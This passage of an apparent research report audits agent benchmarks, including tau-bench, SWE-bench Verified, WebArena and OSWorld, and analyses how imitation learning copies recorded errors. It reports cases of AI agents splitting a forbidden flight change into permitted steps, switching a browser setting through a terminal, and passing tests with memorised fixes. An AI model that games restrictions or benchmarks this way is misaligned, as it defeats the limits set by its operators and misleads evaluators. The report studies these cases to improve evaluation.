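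The retail exchange breaks a rule that an item may be exchanged only for a different option of the same product. The old gold action gave the same item number for the returned item and its replacement, so the customer who wanted the cheapest version would have received the one they already had. The list contains two more such exchanges, for an e-reader and a pair of boots. The e-reader customer wanted a seven-inch model if the shop had one, and the new action orders it. Since tau-bench produces its gold state by executing the gold actions, the shop's tool must have accepted these exchanges.

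In the third case, the gold outcome gave two passengers the wrong first names. An agent had to book tickets under those names to pass, so it would have failed if it had booked for the people the customer named. The request alone shows the error, without any domain rule, because it contains the right names.

These three corrections replace wrong targets. Cuadron and colleagues describe the target for the new one-person booking as ambiguous, because the passenger could check three bags without charge but the old gold outcome accepted only a booking with none. They gave such tasks a list of acceptable action sequences instead of just one. For a booking with three passengers, the list accepts totals of 0, 3, 6 and 9 bags. They did the same for cancellation reasons in the shop tasks. The rules permit either "ordered by mistake" or "no longer needed", but the database records the reason, so an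 agent could previously cancel the right order with a permitted reason and still fail.

The baggage correction depends on which rules apply. The airline rules that Barres and colleagues published with tau2-bench include "Do not add checked bags that the user does not need." Under that rule, a customer with no luggage should get a booking with no bags, so the old gold outcome is the only right one. A developer can therefore repair an ambiguous target by accepting more outcomes or by adding a rule that leaves only one, but doing both would reward agents for breaking the new rule.

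### Corrections that raise new doubts

In task 12 of Amazon's airline list, a customer wants to fly from a different airport. The old gold actions changed the flights within the existing reservation and charged for a checked bag. The new ones cancel the reservation, book a new round trip between Detroit and New York's JFK airport for $311 and include the bag for free. The free bag is right, because every economy passenger may check at least one. Cuadron and colleagues justify the cancellation and rebooking by calling the direct change "brittle" and cancellation "often safer", but they don't cite a rule against changing the existing reservation.

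The tau2-bench airline rules let an agent change flights only if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. Two of tau2-bench's tasks are meant partly to test this rule, according to their descriptions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets. So the old gold outcome was wrong, and this rule is a stronger reason than the one Amazon gave.

The corrected outcome may be wrong too. Under the same rules, an agent may cancel an unused reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Amazon's explanation doesn't show that this reservation met any of these conditions. If it met none, the correction replaced a forbidden change with a forbidden cancellation. An agent following the rules would then have to leave the old reservation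 alone and could at most sell the customer a second ticket.

The last case in the table looks worse. A customer claims that somebody at the airline has already approved a cancellation by phone. In the old gold actions, the agent looked up the booking but didn't change it. Cuadron and colleagues added the cancellation to reflect what they call the user's prior approval, but a claim of approval is not one of the airline's conditions for cancellation. The Hugging Face descriptions include what appears to be the same task, with the opposite purpose. There, the customer tries to obtain a forbidden cancellation, more than 24 hours after booking, by saying that someone has approved it. If the two tasks are the same, Amazon turned a correct refusal into a wrong target, and an agent trained on the corrected version would learn to accept a customer's unverified claim of approval.

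An annotator can't tell from the transcript whether anyone approved the cancellation. The headphones refund had the same problem, because the manager's approval wasn't logged. A rule about how agents should confirm an approval would settle both cases.

Several other corrections remove a cancellation because the agent should first ask the customer or present the options. In one, the customer has two flights on the same day and wants to drop one. The old gold actions cancelled a particular reservation without asking which, while the new ones only look up the details. This prevents a premature cancellation, but the gold outcome is now a database in which both flights remain. If the agent asks, the customer picks a flight and the agent properly cancels it, the final state differs from the new gold outcome and the agent fails. Cuadron and colleagues also rewrote instructions, and a new instruction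 may keep the customer from choosing. If none does, the correction moved the error to a later point in the conversation.

A last group of corrections probably has no effect on the reward. Some remove a calculation or a lookup from the gold actions, and others accept two cancellations in either order. Tau-bench compares final databases, and both orders lead to the same one, so accepting only one order should not have penalised correct agents, though Cuadron and colleagues argue that it did. These changes would matter to a developer who compares lists of calls or trains an agent to imitate them.

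The full task data might resolve some of these doubts. Still, corrections are annotations too, so they need the same check against the rules as the originals. Sierra's announcement of tau3-bench doesn't list which of Amazon's corrections it adopted, so the main benchmark may never have included the doubtful ones.

### How the audits counted faulty tasks

In Amazon's audit, Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked detail. In one example, a customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. They listed 24 corrections to airline gold actions and 18 to retail ones. They also estimated that errors had capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks, which implies that a correct agent could not pass roughly 15 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks.

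These counts measure different things. An agent may happen to pick the right card, so a vague instruction lowers the success rate without making the task impossible. Corrections that only reorder calls don't change what an agent can score. About ten of the 18 retail corrections change the required database or accept an additional one, which is close to the nine tasks that the 92% ceiling implies.

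Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 tasks. Amazon's list also has 24 airline corrections, and Princeton's pages link to the Amazon paper. But Princeton's pages group the problems by kind and give no task numbers, so the two sets of 24 may not be identical.

In May 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues published a task-by-task list in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They learned of Amazon's audit only after finishing their own, which makes comparing the two more informative. They searched the logs of 13 models for two warning signs. One was a success rate below 5% across all agents. The other was a task that more capable agents failed more often than weaker ones, which can happen when the gold outcome breaks a rule that the better agents follow.

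From these cases they wrote a checklist for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each failed run, the judge received the transcript, the airline's rules and the gold answer. It had to decide whether the agent had obeyed the rules, whether it had reasonably done what the customer wanted, and whether a fault in the benchmark best explained the failure. The researchers then checked every task themselves. They judged 25 of the 50 faulty and sorted them by cause:

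- In nine tasks, the gold outcome conflicted with the airline's rules.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the scoring was at fault.

All nine gold outcomes in the first group give the customer something that the rules forbid. Five cancel a reservation that the agent should have left alone, three issue a certificate without the required change or cancellation, and one changes a destination. The errors favour the customer, as those of a clerk under pressure would, even though the airline has no real customers and the annotators had nothing to gain from generosity. One possible reason is that an annotator who starts from a request tends to write down the actions that would fulfil it. Another is that the search for errors relied on failed runs, so it would more easily find gold outcomes that cause careful agents to fail for refusing.

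The other two groups mix wrong targets with other faults. Three of the eight ambiguous tasks went wrong at least partly because the simulated customer departed from the script, for example by cancelling a trip instead of asking for a certificate. Mistakes by the simulated customer are common. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations, and the annotators found such mistakes in 47, including 13 in which they were serious enough to prevent success. The eight database and scoring faults include a name and a birth date that differ from the customer's records, which are wrong targets. They also include two tasks in which the scoring program rejected correct actions because of a mismatch in data types, which is a fault in the program rather than in the target.

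How far did the audits agree?

| Reviewer | Airline tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues, by hand | 25 | – |
| Amazon, by hand | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 |

The two human audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, compared with about 25 expected by chance. Together they flagged 29 tasks, 20 of which appeared in both audits. If the audits missed tasks independently of each other, that overlap implies about 30 faulty tasks in total, so together they may have found nearly everything that this kind of reading can find. But they probably missed some of the same errors, and some of the 29 tasks may be sound. The four tasks that only Amazon flagged could include corrections that merely reorder calls.

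One of the three forbidden certificates was among the five that only Kirgis and colleagues flagged. Amazon had corrected the other two, so even reviewers who know an error well can overlook another instance of it.

The models flagged more tasks than the people did. They caught nearly all of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues rejected, but manual review did not confirm 12 of GPT-5's 35 flags or 9 of Claude's 33. Only 11 tasks went unflagged by all four reviewers. A developer could use such models to choose which tasks a person should read, as Kirgis and colleagues did, but deleting everything the models flagged would remove sound tasks.

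### Repairing tasks and dropping them

After removing the 25 faulty tasks, Kirgis and colleagues recalculated pass^5, or success in all five attempts. The average across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half.

The retained and dropped halves of the benchmark have 25 tasks each, so the average for all 50 is the mean of the two halves' averages. If the retained half averages 40.0% and the whole averages 20.8%, the dropped half averages 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Dropping any 25 tasks on which agents almost never succeed five times in a row would have roughly doubled the score, even if those tasks had been sound but difficult. The rise therefore can't confirm that the tasks were faulty, a conclusion that rests on the manual review. The rise also doesn't show how agents would have done on repaired versions of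 the dropped tasks, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

The effect also looks larger when measured by pass^5 than by single attempts. Princeton HAL's two pages each list 13 agents, which average about 44% success on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 that HAL kept. If both pages cover the same agents, they passed the 24 dropped tasks in about a quarter of attempts. An agent that passes a task by luck a quarter of the time would pass it five times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so vague instructions and doubtful gold outcomes reduce pass^5 almost to zero while agents still pass some single attempts. Those single successes matter in training, because an agent is rewarded whenever it reproduces a wrong gold outcome.

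Amazon's results come closer to measuring the effect of repair, because tau-Bench Verified keeps every task. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, with three runs each. The scores below are for agents without their safeguard:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
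| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |

On average, the repairs raised airline scores by 21 points and retail scores by 5. GPT-5 moved from last of the three models on the original airline tasks to first on the repaired ones, as one would expect if it had followed the rules more often than the old gold outcomes did.

Removing a ceiling of 70% can add at most 30 points, because only the formerly impossible tasks change. GPT-5 gained almost 34, so some of its gain must come from clearer instructions, additional accepted outcomes or variation between runs. The same is true of Claude's 9-point gain in retail, where the ceiling accounts for at most 8. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. Its scores are also valid only if every correction is right. If the cancellation approved by phone is a new wrong target, an agent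 now gets credit for believing the customer.

Whether to repair or drop faulty tasks in a training set depends partly on what they have in common. Dropping them takes little work and can't introduce new errors. But the nine tasks whose gold outcomes break the rules mostly test when to refuse a cancellation or a certificate, so deleting them removes practice at decisions that annotators and agents find hard. Repairing them keeps that practice, as long as somebody checks the new gold outcomes as carefully as the old ones.

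### The upgraded basic-economy ticket

Careful readers of the rules sometimes still disagree about the gold outcome. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a tau2-bench task in which a distressed customer wanted to change a flight booked in basic economy, the cheapest class. The airline doesn't allow changes to such tickets, and the gold outcome was a refusal. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket to a higher class and then changed the flight, which the benchmark scored as a failure.

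Anthropic considered the solution legitimate, and the wording of the rules supports that view. In the version that Barres and colleagues published, an agent can't change the flights of a basic-economy reservation. But it may move any reservation to another cabin, "including basic economy", as long as the flights stay the same and the customer hasn't flown any of them. The customer pays the difference in price. After the upgrade, the reservation is no longer in basic economy, so the agent may switch it to other flights between the same airports. On this reading, the upgraded booking belongs among the acceptable final states. A refusal might belong there too, since no rule requires the agent to look for this solution, and the gold outcome would then be ambiguous.

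The opposite reading is that the agent found a loophole. Basic economy is cheap partly because its buyers give up the right to change flights, and the ban on changes restricts little if an agent can avoid it with two tool calls. The airline's rules also tell agents not to offer procedures that neither the user nor the tools have provided. An agent that suggests the upgrade unprompted may break that rule, but one that upgrades at the customer's request would not. If this reading is right, the gold outcome is correct, and rewarding the upgrade would teach agents to split a forbidden action into permitted steps. Anthropic itself noted that in other settings, a clever way around an intended restriction could count as gaming the rules.

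Other gold outcomes in the benchmark favour the first reading. Task 14 in Amazon's list concerns a customer with a basic-economy ticket from Newark to Los Angeles who wants a nonstop flight. Cuadron and colleagues state the rule as upgrading to economy before changing the flight, and one of the two sequences they accept does this in two calls, the same route that Opus 4.5 took. The other goes directly to the nonstop flight, which looks like the forbidden change unless the same call also raises the cabin class. (Task numbers are a poor guide here. In the list by Kirgis and colleagues, the airline task numbered 32 has a different problem, an unspecified payment method and free bags.)

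Two other corrected tasks rely on similar workarounds. In one, the customer wants to cancel a reservation, so the agent upgrades it to business class, which can be cancelled. The old gold action upgraded it only to economy. The other is the task with the wrong passenger names. The rules allow one travel certificate per reservation, and the customer has several, so the gold actions split the party into separate bookings and use one certificate for each. Cuadron and colleagues call this a "trick" and keep it, correcting only the names.

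An agent trained on both these tasks and the one that Opus 4.5 failed would be rewarded for working around a restriction in some conversations and for respecting it in another. The customers may differ in what they asked for or were willing to pay, which could justify different outcomes. If they don't, changing a single gold outcome would only move the contradiction to another task. A rule on whether customers may upgrade a ticket in order to change or cancel it would settle all the upgrade cases at once. That rule would be the airline's to choose, but since the airline is fictional, Sierra has to decide.

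## Corrections to other suites built from recorded work

Auditors have also corrected several suites that, unlike tau-bench, take their answers from recorded work, such as conversations, taps on a phone and merged code changes. Many of the faults they found arose when someone turned a record into a task, which developers who train on logs also have to do.

### MultiWOZ: conversations with annotated states

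MultiWOZ, first released in 2018, contains more than 10,000 written conversations about trains, taxis, hotels, restaurants and other services. In each, one person played the customer and another the automated assistant. The stored answer for each turn is the *dialogue state*, a list of what the customer has asked for so far, such as a Portuguese restaurant in the centre of town. A model gets credit for a turn only if it reproduces the whole list. The state describes the request rather than the booking, so it can be wrong even when the booking was right.

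Three rounds of corrections to MultiWOZ left many errors in place. For *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), a different group of annotators relabelled the states, which fixed 32% of the state annotations, according to *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021). *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) then fixed errors in another 17.3% of the utterances. It also allowed several spellings of the same value, which Ye and colleagues consider risky because "Peking" could be short for a restaurant or a university. Version 2.3 dealt mainly with a different kind of label.

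Ye and colleagues rechecked the 2,000 conversations in version 2.1's validation and test sets. They did the work themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, and went through everything twice in a month. They changed the state in 41% of turns and 66% of conversations. These shares exaggerate the number of separate mistakes because each state carries over the entries from earlier turns, so one early error counts again in every later turn. About 35% of the changes filled in a missing value, and 31% removed a value that didn't belong there. The rest replaced one value with another or recorded that the customer had no preference.

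Some of the old values were plainly wrong. For example, a customer asked for a taxi to the museum of classical archaeology, but the annotation named the museum of archaeology and anthropology. Other changes only settled a convention. One customer wanted a train leaving after 10:00, and an annotator recorded the time as 10:15. Ye and colleagues call such adjustments reasonable but changed the value to 10:00 because nobody could say how many minutes to add.

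All eight models tested scored higher on version 2.4 than on 2.1, by 5 to 17 percentage points. STAR was the best on both and rose from 56.4% to 73.6%. SOM-DST moved from fifth place to second, while SimpleTOD fell from fourth to seventh. Earlier corrections had less consistent effects. TRADE, another of the eight, scored 48.6% on the original data but 45.6% on version 2.1, so a change in scores doesn't reliably indicate whether a correction was right.

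Five students compared the old and new annotations in 50 conversations. They preferred the new one in about 20% of cases and the old one in about 1%. That 1% mostly concerned customers who wrote "hotel" and may have meant any place to stay. Ye and colleagues had read each conversation to the end to find out what the customer meant, while the students tended to consider only the earlier turns. A label based on later turns may be true but unfair to an agent that has to act before seeing them. A developer who reconstructs a request from a finished log can create the same problem.

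### AndroidControl: recorded taps

AndroidControl is closer to a log, because its answers are things people did on a phone. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) describes how 20 trained annotators carried out everyday tasks on real Android phones, such as setting an alarm for Saturday mornings. Over a year, they recorded 15,283 demonstrations in 833 apps. The annotators wrote the requests themselves, operated the phones through a web page that stored every action and screenshot, and tagged their own recordings as successful, failed or infeasible.

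The stored answer for each step is the action a person took, which a model has to predict from the request and the current screen. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, began to doubt these answers when training on more of the data sometimes made their models less accurate. They first relaxed the scoring rule, which had required a model to tap almost exactly where the person did, and accepted any point on the same button. They then collected the samples that three strong models had all failed. A language model classified each fault and proposed a correction, and human experts checked a large random subset of the proposals.

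They sorted the faults into three kinds, with an example of each:

- *Wrong answer.* In the art app Artsy, search results for literature were already on the screen, but the recorded action was a swipe to the left. The corrected answer is to tap one of the results.
- *Several valid actions.* A request to find a recipe for venison goulash had typing as its only answer. The corrected version also accepts tapping the search bar first.
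- *Unclear request.* A request to find literature artwork by a particular artist didn't mention where in the app to look. The new request names the section to open.

The last correction makes the recorded action easier to justify, but it also reveals some of the steps the model was supposed to work out. The final state may still have been right despite the wrong swipe, since a person can swipe back and finish the task. In that case, a record of only the final state would be correct, but training on every recorded action would teach the model to make the wrong swipe.

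The size of the problem is uncertain. Leung and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the benchmark is flawed, but they also report three kinds of fault affecting 37.6%, 8.1% and 24.1% of the samples, about 70% in total. The 70% can't apply to the whole benchmark, because one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-235B, succeeded on 61% of the hard samples even under the old scoring rule, so the three can't all have failed on 70%. The percentages probably refer to the samples that all three failed, which made up about 30% of the benchmark. If so, about 21% of all samples are faulty and about 11% have a wrong answer. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which includes a separate corrected version, puts errors in AndroidControl's action types and coordinates at roughly 20%.

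Leung and colleagues measured the effects of their two changes separately on the hard samples:

| Model | Original benchmark | New scoring rule | New rule and corrected samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |

Most of the gain came from fixing the scoring rule, where the error was in the checking program rather than the answers. Correcting the samples added only 3 to 5 points. These corrections could hardly have lowered the scores, because the auditors had looked for errors only where the models had failed.

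### SWE-bench: merged code changes

SWE-bench is built from fixes that programmers made in their ordinary work on software projects. An agent receives a problem reported to one of those projects, and its change has to pass the tests that came with the original fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two reviews of these tasks. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three working independently on each. They looked for vague descriptions, tests that reject a correct fix, and tests that could fail because of the computer's setup. OpenAI released 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified, though some of the other 1,199 may also have been sound.

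Of the 500 problems, the second review covered 138 that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), and all 82 had passed the first review.

In 49 of these, the tests require a detail that the agent couldn't be expected to know. For example, users of pylint, a program that checks Python code, asked for its diagrams to include type information. The programmer who made the change wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. The name isn't in the users' report, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

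In another 26, the tests check behaviour that the description leaves out. For example, a programmer working on the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three reported issues in one change, but the task includes only one of the reports. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 problems have other faults.

Each example's target is ambiguous, though the recorded code isn't wrong, because a reviewer who had only the task's description would also accept other changes. The SymPy problem is likely to occur in a shop too. A customer may ask for a refund by email and a new delivery address by telephone, and the clerk may handle both in one session. If the log contains only the email, the final state includes a new address that isn't requested in the task.

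OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and, in February 2026, recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It cited the faulty tests and the fact that models had been trained on the problems and their fixes. The two reasons are connected, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the arbitrary details that a faulty test may require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require an `edit_only` parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about that parameter memorized from the software's release notes.

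If all 82 faulty problems were impossible without such knowledge, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6%. That ceiling is approximate, since some of the faults made a problem very difficult rather than impossible. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI didn't repair the tasks, so the effect of corrected targets on scores is unknown.

### Answers that went out of date

Some stored answers were right at first but later became wrong. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a suite of 89 command-line tasks for agents, changed 28 of the tasks. Nine of these depended on material from the internet that had changed, even though the software on the test machines was frozen. Another eight gave the agent too little computing power or time for at least one valid approach. Others had instructions that didn't match the tests, such as a task that asked for a PostgreSQL query while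 the tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

Most of the agents the team tested scored higher on the new version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%, and no task remained unsolved. Terminal-Bench credits many of the fixes to user reports, so a stale task could stay in the suite until someone reported it.

Live websites change faster. *OSWorld* is a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop and web applications. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a task that required exporting a file from speedtest.net, a feature the site later removed. Reservation tasks needed new dates, and sometimes new places, because the old ones were no longer available. The lab now marks tasks that outside changes are likely to break.

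WebArena, a suite of 812 tasks, avoids most of this by running its own copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and other websites. But its map site stopped returning search results in April 2025, according to *WebChoreArena* (2025). *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 WebArena tasks because the Wikipedia data they need would not download. It also dropped questions from another suite, WebWalkerQA, when the websites no longer contained the evidence for the stored answer.

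### Wrong answers and faulty checkers on websites and desktops

People wrote the answers in WebArena and OSWorld, so these suites are further from logs, but some of their audits are useful because they separate errors in the reference answers from errors in the programs that check agents' answers. *AgentOccam* (2024) sorted its WebArena corrections into these two classes, and *WebChoreArena* counted both. Of the 684 tasks outside the map site, 229 were failed by all three agents tested. A manual review of those 229 found annotation errors, including ambiguous requests, in 75 and problems with the checking program in 59. In a typical checking problem, the program required an exact string, although the request hadn't told the agent to reply with only that string. Annotation errors affect at least 11% of the 684 tasks, and checking problems affect at least 9%. *WebChoreArena* concludes that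 scores would level off at around 80%.

*Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 of WebArena's 812 tasks. One correction changed the number of orders in a stored answer from 24 to 21, but others fixed spelling mistakes such as "canlled" or replaced a web address, so fewer than 71 of the tasks must have had wrong answers.

XLANG Lab put more than 400 hours of work into four rounds of checks before releasing OSWorld in 2024, but still received about 300 reports of problems. About ten people spent two months on the repairs. Some stored answers were wrong because annotators had marked feasible tasks as impossible. In one such task, a user wanted a custom background in the code editor VS Code, which has no built-in option for one, but an agent could add it with an extension.

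Other requests were ambiguous. One was to combine two tables, with no instruction about the second header row. Another was to double-space two paragraphs, and the stored answer allowed only one way of treating the empty line between them. The lab usually changed the checking program to accept more outcomes and left the request alone, so that new scores would remain comparable with old ones. Sometimes it narrowed the request instead, for example by requiring the agent to use only built-in features.

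Such a restriction matters when an agent finds an unexpected route. *Surfer 2* describes a task that people had labelled infeasible because Chrome had no visible language setting. The agent changed the browser's language to Korean by typing commands in a terminal. Whether the label was wrong depends on whether the user would have accepted the use of a terminal. The upgraded basic-economy ticket in tau-bench raises the same question.

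The 300 reports don't give an error rate, because several may concern the same task and many were about slow loading, blocked access or overly strict comparisons. The *OSWorld* project released a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026.

### Which faults to expect in real logs

| Suite | Origin of the answers | What the auditors examined | Changed or faulty | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
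| MultiWOZ 2.4 | Annotated human conversations | Whole validation and test sets | 41% of turns | Up 5 to 17 points |
| AndroidControl-Curated | Recorded taps | Samples that three models failed | Probably about 21% of samples | Up 3 to 6 points from corrected samples |
| SWE-bench Verified | Merged code and its tests | 138 problems that o3 often failed | 82 of 500 problems | Not measured |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Written tasks and tests | Problems found by the team and users | 28 of 89 tasks | Largest gain 12.1% |
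| WebArena | Written answers | 229 tasks that three agents failed | 134 of 684 tasks | Estimated ceiling of 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Written answers | About 300 reports | No count of tasks | Not separated from other changes |

The most common fault across these suites is a request that omits something the stored answer depends on, such as the name of a function or how to treat a header row. Real logs probably have this fault too, perhaps more often. A customer who writes to a shop can leave out details because the clerk can look up the account or ask a question, and a programmer may have discussed a change with colleagues before making it. Recorded work also naturally contains stray actions, outcomes that reflect several requests at once, and circumstances that have since changed.

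Other faults come from how people write benchmarks and are less likely in outcomes taken from logs. Missing values were the most common error in MultiWOZ, but a refund appears in a shop's database without anyone annotating it. A database is also unlikely to count 24 orders when there were 21. Faults caused by too little computing power come from the test machine.

However, these suites contain few domain rules. A phone user may set any alarm they like, and MultiWOZ's dialogue states don't depend on whether the assistant was allowed to make a booking. The suites contain almost no outcomes like the late headphones refund, so the error rates in the table can't be used to estimate how often clerks grant forbidden requests. Tau-bench provides better evidence of that kind of error, even though its clerks are imaginary.

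### Audits that begin with failed tasks

The auditors of AndroidControl, SWE-bench Verified and WebArena saved time by reading the tasks that models had failed. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it can't measure how common they are. Let F be the share of tasks that the models failed, f the share of those that is faulty, and g the faulty share of the remaining tasks. The overall error rate is

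F·f + (1 − F)·g

For SWE-bench Verified, F is 0.276 and f is 0.594, so the audited problems contribute 16.4 percentage points to the overall fault rate. OpenAI's audit contains no estimate of g, the fault rate among the other 362 problems. The overall rate is 20% if g is 5%, and 31% if g is 20%.

Even f depends on which model the auditors used. Suppose a weaker model had failed 250 of the 500 problems, including the same 82 faulty ones. If the additional problems were sound, the auditors would have reported a rate of 33% instead of 59% for the same benchmark. The review in *WebChoreArena* found faults in 58.5% of the failed tasks, almost the same as OpenAI's figure, but this doesn't mean the two suites are equally reliable.

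There are good reasons to think g is above zero. In the SWE-Gym audit, more than half of the faulty tasks were ones the model sometimes solved. Models also pass a task with a wrong target when they make the recorded mistake themselves.

Reviews of individual runs are one-sided for the same reason. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, checked GPT-5.5's failed runs on 165 tasks selected from WebArena. In each of four settings, they found between 9 and 14 successes that the checking program had rejected, which raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They didn't recheck the runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score. Some of those passes may have been wrong. In the original benchmark, for example, an agent could pass a data-retrieval task by opening the right page without retrieving anything, according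 to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*.

That example comes from *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks. Broader reviews of this kind can find checks that are too lenient as well as checks that are too strict. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues examined the checking programs for all 82 public tasks they could run from another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam. After review, 158 suspected faults remained, of which 91 made a program too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One program that scored an analysis of gene activity ignored every gene the agent had wrongly included. They ran counterexamples and confirmed that the programs for 27 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

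These were faults in checking programs, so the ratio of lenient to strict errors may differ for stored answers. But an audit limited to failures would probably have missed most of the lenient errors. To estimate g for SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI would have had to give the same six-person review to a random sample of the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably.

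## What imitation learns from wrong outcomes

Checks and audits miss some wrong outcomes, so a developer who trains on logs also trains on those. Their effect depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the clerks' mistakes along with their good work, including how often they made each mistake.

### Copying the clerks' error rate

Suppose a shop's logs contain many requests for late refunds, and the clerks wrongly paid 20% of them. Suppose also that nothing in the messages, tool results or rules distinguishes the requests they paid from those they refused. Let p be the share they paid, and π the probability that the model assigns to paying. Fine-tuning minimises the average negative log probability of the recorded actions, which here is

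L(π) = −p·log π − (1 − p)·log(1 − π)

The derivative is zero at π = p, so a perfectly fitted model gives the wrong refund a probability of 20%. A model that always refused would follow the rules better, but it would assign zero probability to a fifth of the recorded actions, so its loss would be infinite. Putting the 30-day rule in the prompt doesn't solve this, because the same rule would appear in the prompt for both the wrong refunds and the refusals.

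The agent's behaviour also depends on how it picks an action from these probabilities, which developers control with a setting called *temperature*, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 1, the agent wrongly pays 20% of late requests, as the clerks did. At T = 0.5, it pays 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²), or 5.9%. As T approaches 0, the agent always takes the most likely action, so it never pays. But if the clerks wrongly paid 60% of late requests, paying is the most likely action, and lowering T below 1 makes the agent wrongly pay more often than the clerks did.

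The cases in a real log can usually be told apart. Suppose a fifth of the customers plead, and the clerks wrongly pay 60% of those customers and 10% of the others. The overall rate is still 20%, but the messages show who is pleading, so the model learns a separate rate for each group.

| Wrong refunds by the clerks | Agent at T = 1 | Agent at T = 0.5 | Agent taking the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
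| 20% of all late requests | 20% | 5.9% | 0% |
| 60% of all late requests | 60% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 60% when customers plead, 10% otherwise | 20% | 14.8% | 20% |

In the last row, an agent that takes the most likely action pays every customer who pleads and nobody else. Its overall error rate is the same as the clerks', but a developer who tested it only on calm customers would find no errors.

These figures treat the decision as a single choice. A language model generates its actions token by token, and the temperature applies to each token, so the figures are exact only if a single token determines whether the model pays.

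### When a model outperforms its teachers

The first row of the table shows a model that makes fewer mistakes than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this is possible. They assume that k experts label the examples, with an expert chosen at random each time. A model with unlimited data then learns the average of the experts' probabilities,

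f(y | x) = (f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x)) / k

where x is the situation and y the action. At T = 1, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best expert. At a low temperature, the model takes the action with the highest average probability, which works like a majority vote. (Their formal definition of temperature differs from the usual rule above, but the vote is the same as T approaches 0.)

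The vote can help, for example, in a shop with three clerks. One knows the rules for refunds, one the rules for exchanges, and one the rules for warranties. Outside their own subject, each guesses between two options. If the three subjects are equally common, each clerk is right two thirds of the time. On any one subject, the average probability of the right action across the three clerks is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, also two thirds. Since that is more than half, a model that takes the most likely action is right every time.

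The result depends on the clerks making different mistakes. If all three believe the refund limit is 60 days, they will all refund headphones that arrived 41 days ago. Every vote is then for a mistaken refund, and neither a lower temperature nor more logs from the same shop will change that.

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, using only games between players below a set rating. At a temperature close to 0, the models trained on games between players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about a 1500 level. The model trained on games between players rated up to 1500 didn't clearly play better than the players in its training data.

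This is probably because stronger players differ less from one another. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied most in the set of players rated up to 1000 and least in the set rated up to 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000 player resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't just a 2000 player who makes random errors. Three models are too few to confirm this explanation, although simpler experiments with artificial labels showed the same pattern.

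Customer-service logs are likely to contain both scattered and shared errors. Misread dates are scattered, and sampling at a low temperature can remove many of them. But clerks in one shop have the same training, unclear rules and insistent customers, so they will also make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote doesn't cancel those. In tau-bench's airline tasks, the nine gold outcomes that broke the rules all erred in the customer's favour.

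### Code models and historical bugs

The most direct evidence that models reproduce recorded mistakes comes from programming, because version histories contain both a bug and its fix. An early study, *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023), used 16,899 bugs from open-source Java projects. Each was a mistake in a single statement, such as a call to the wrong method. The study gave a model the code before the faulty statement and compared its continuation with the bug and the fix.

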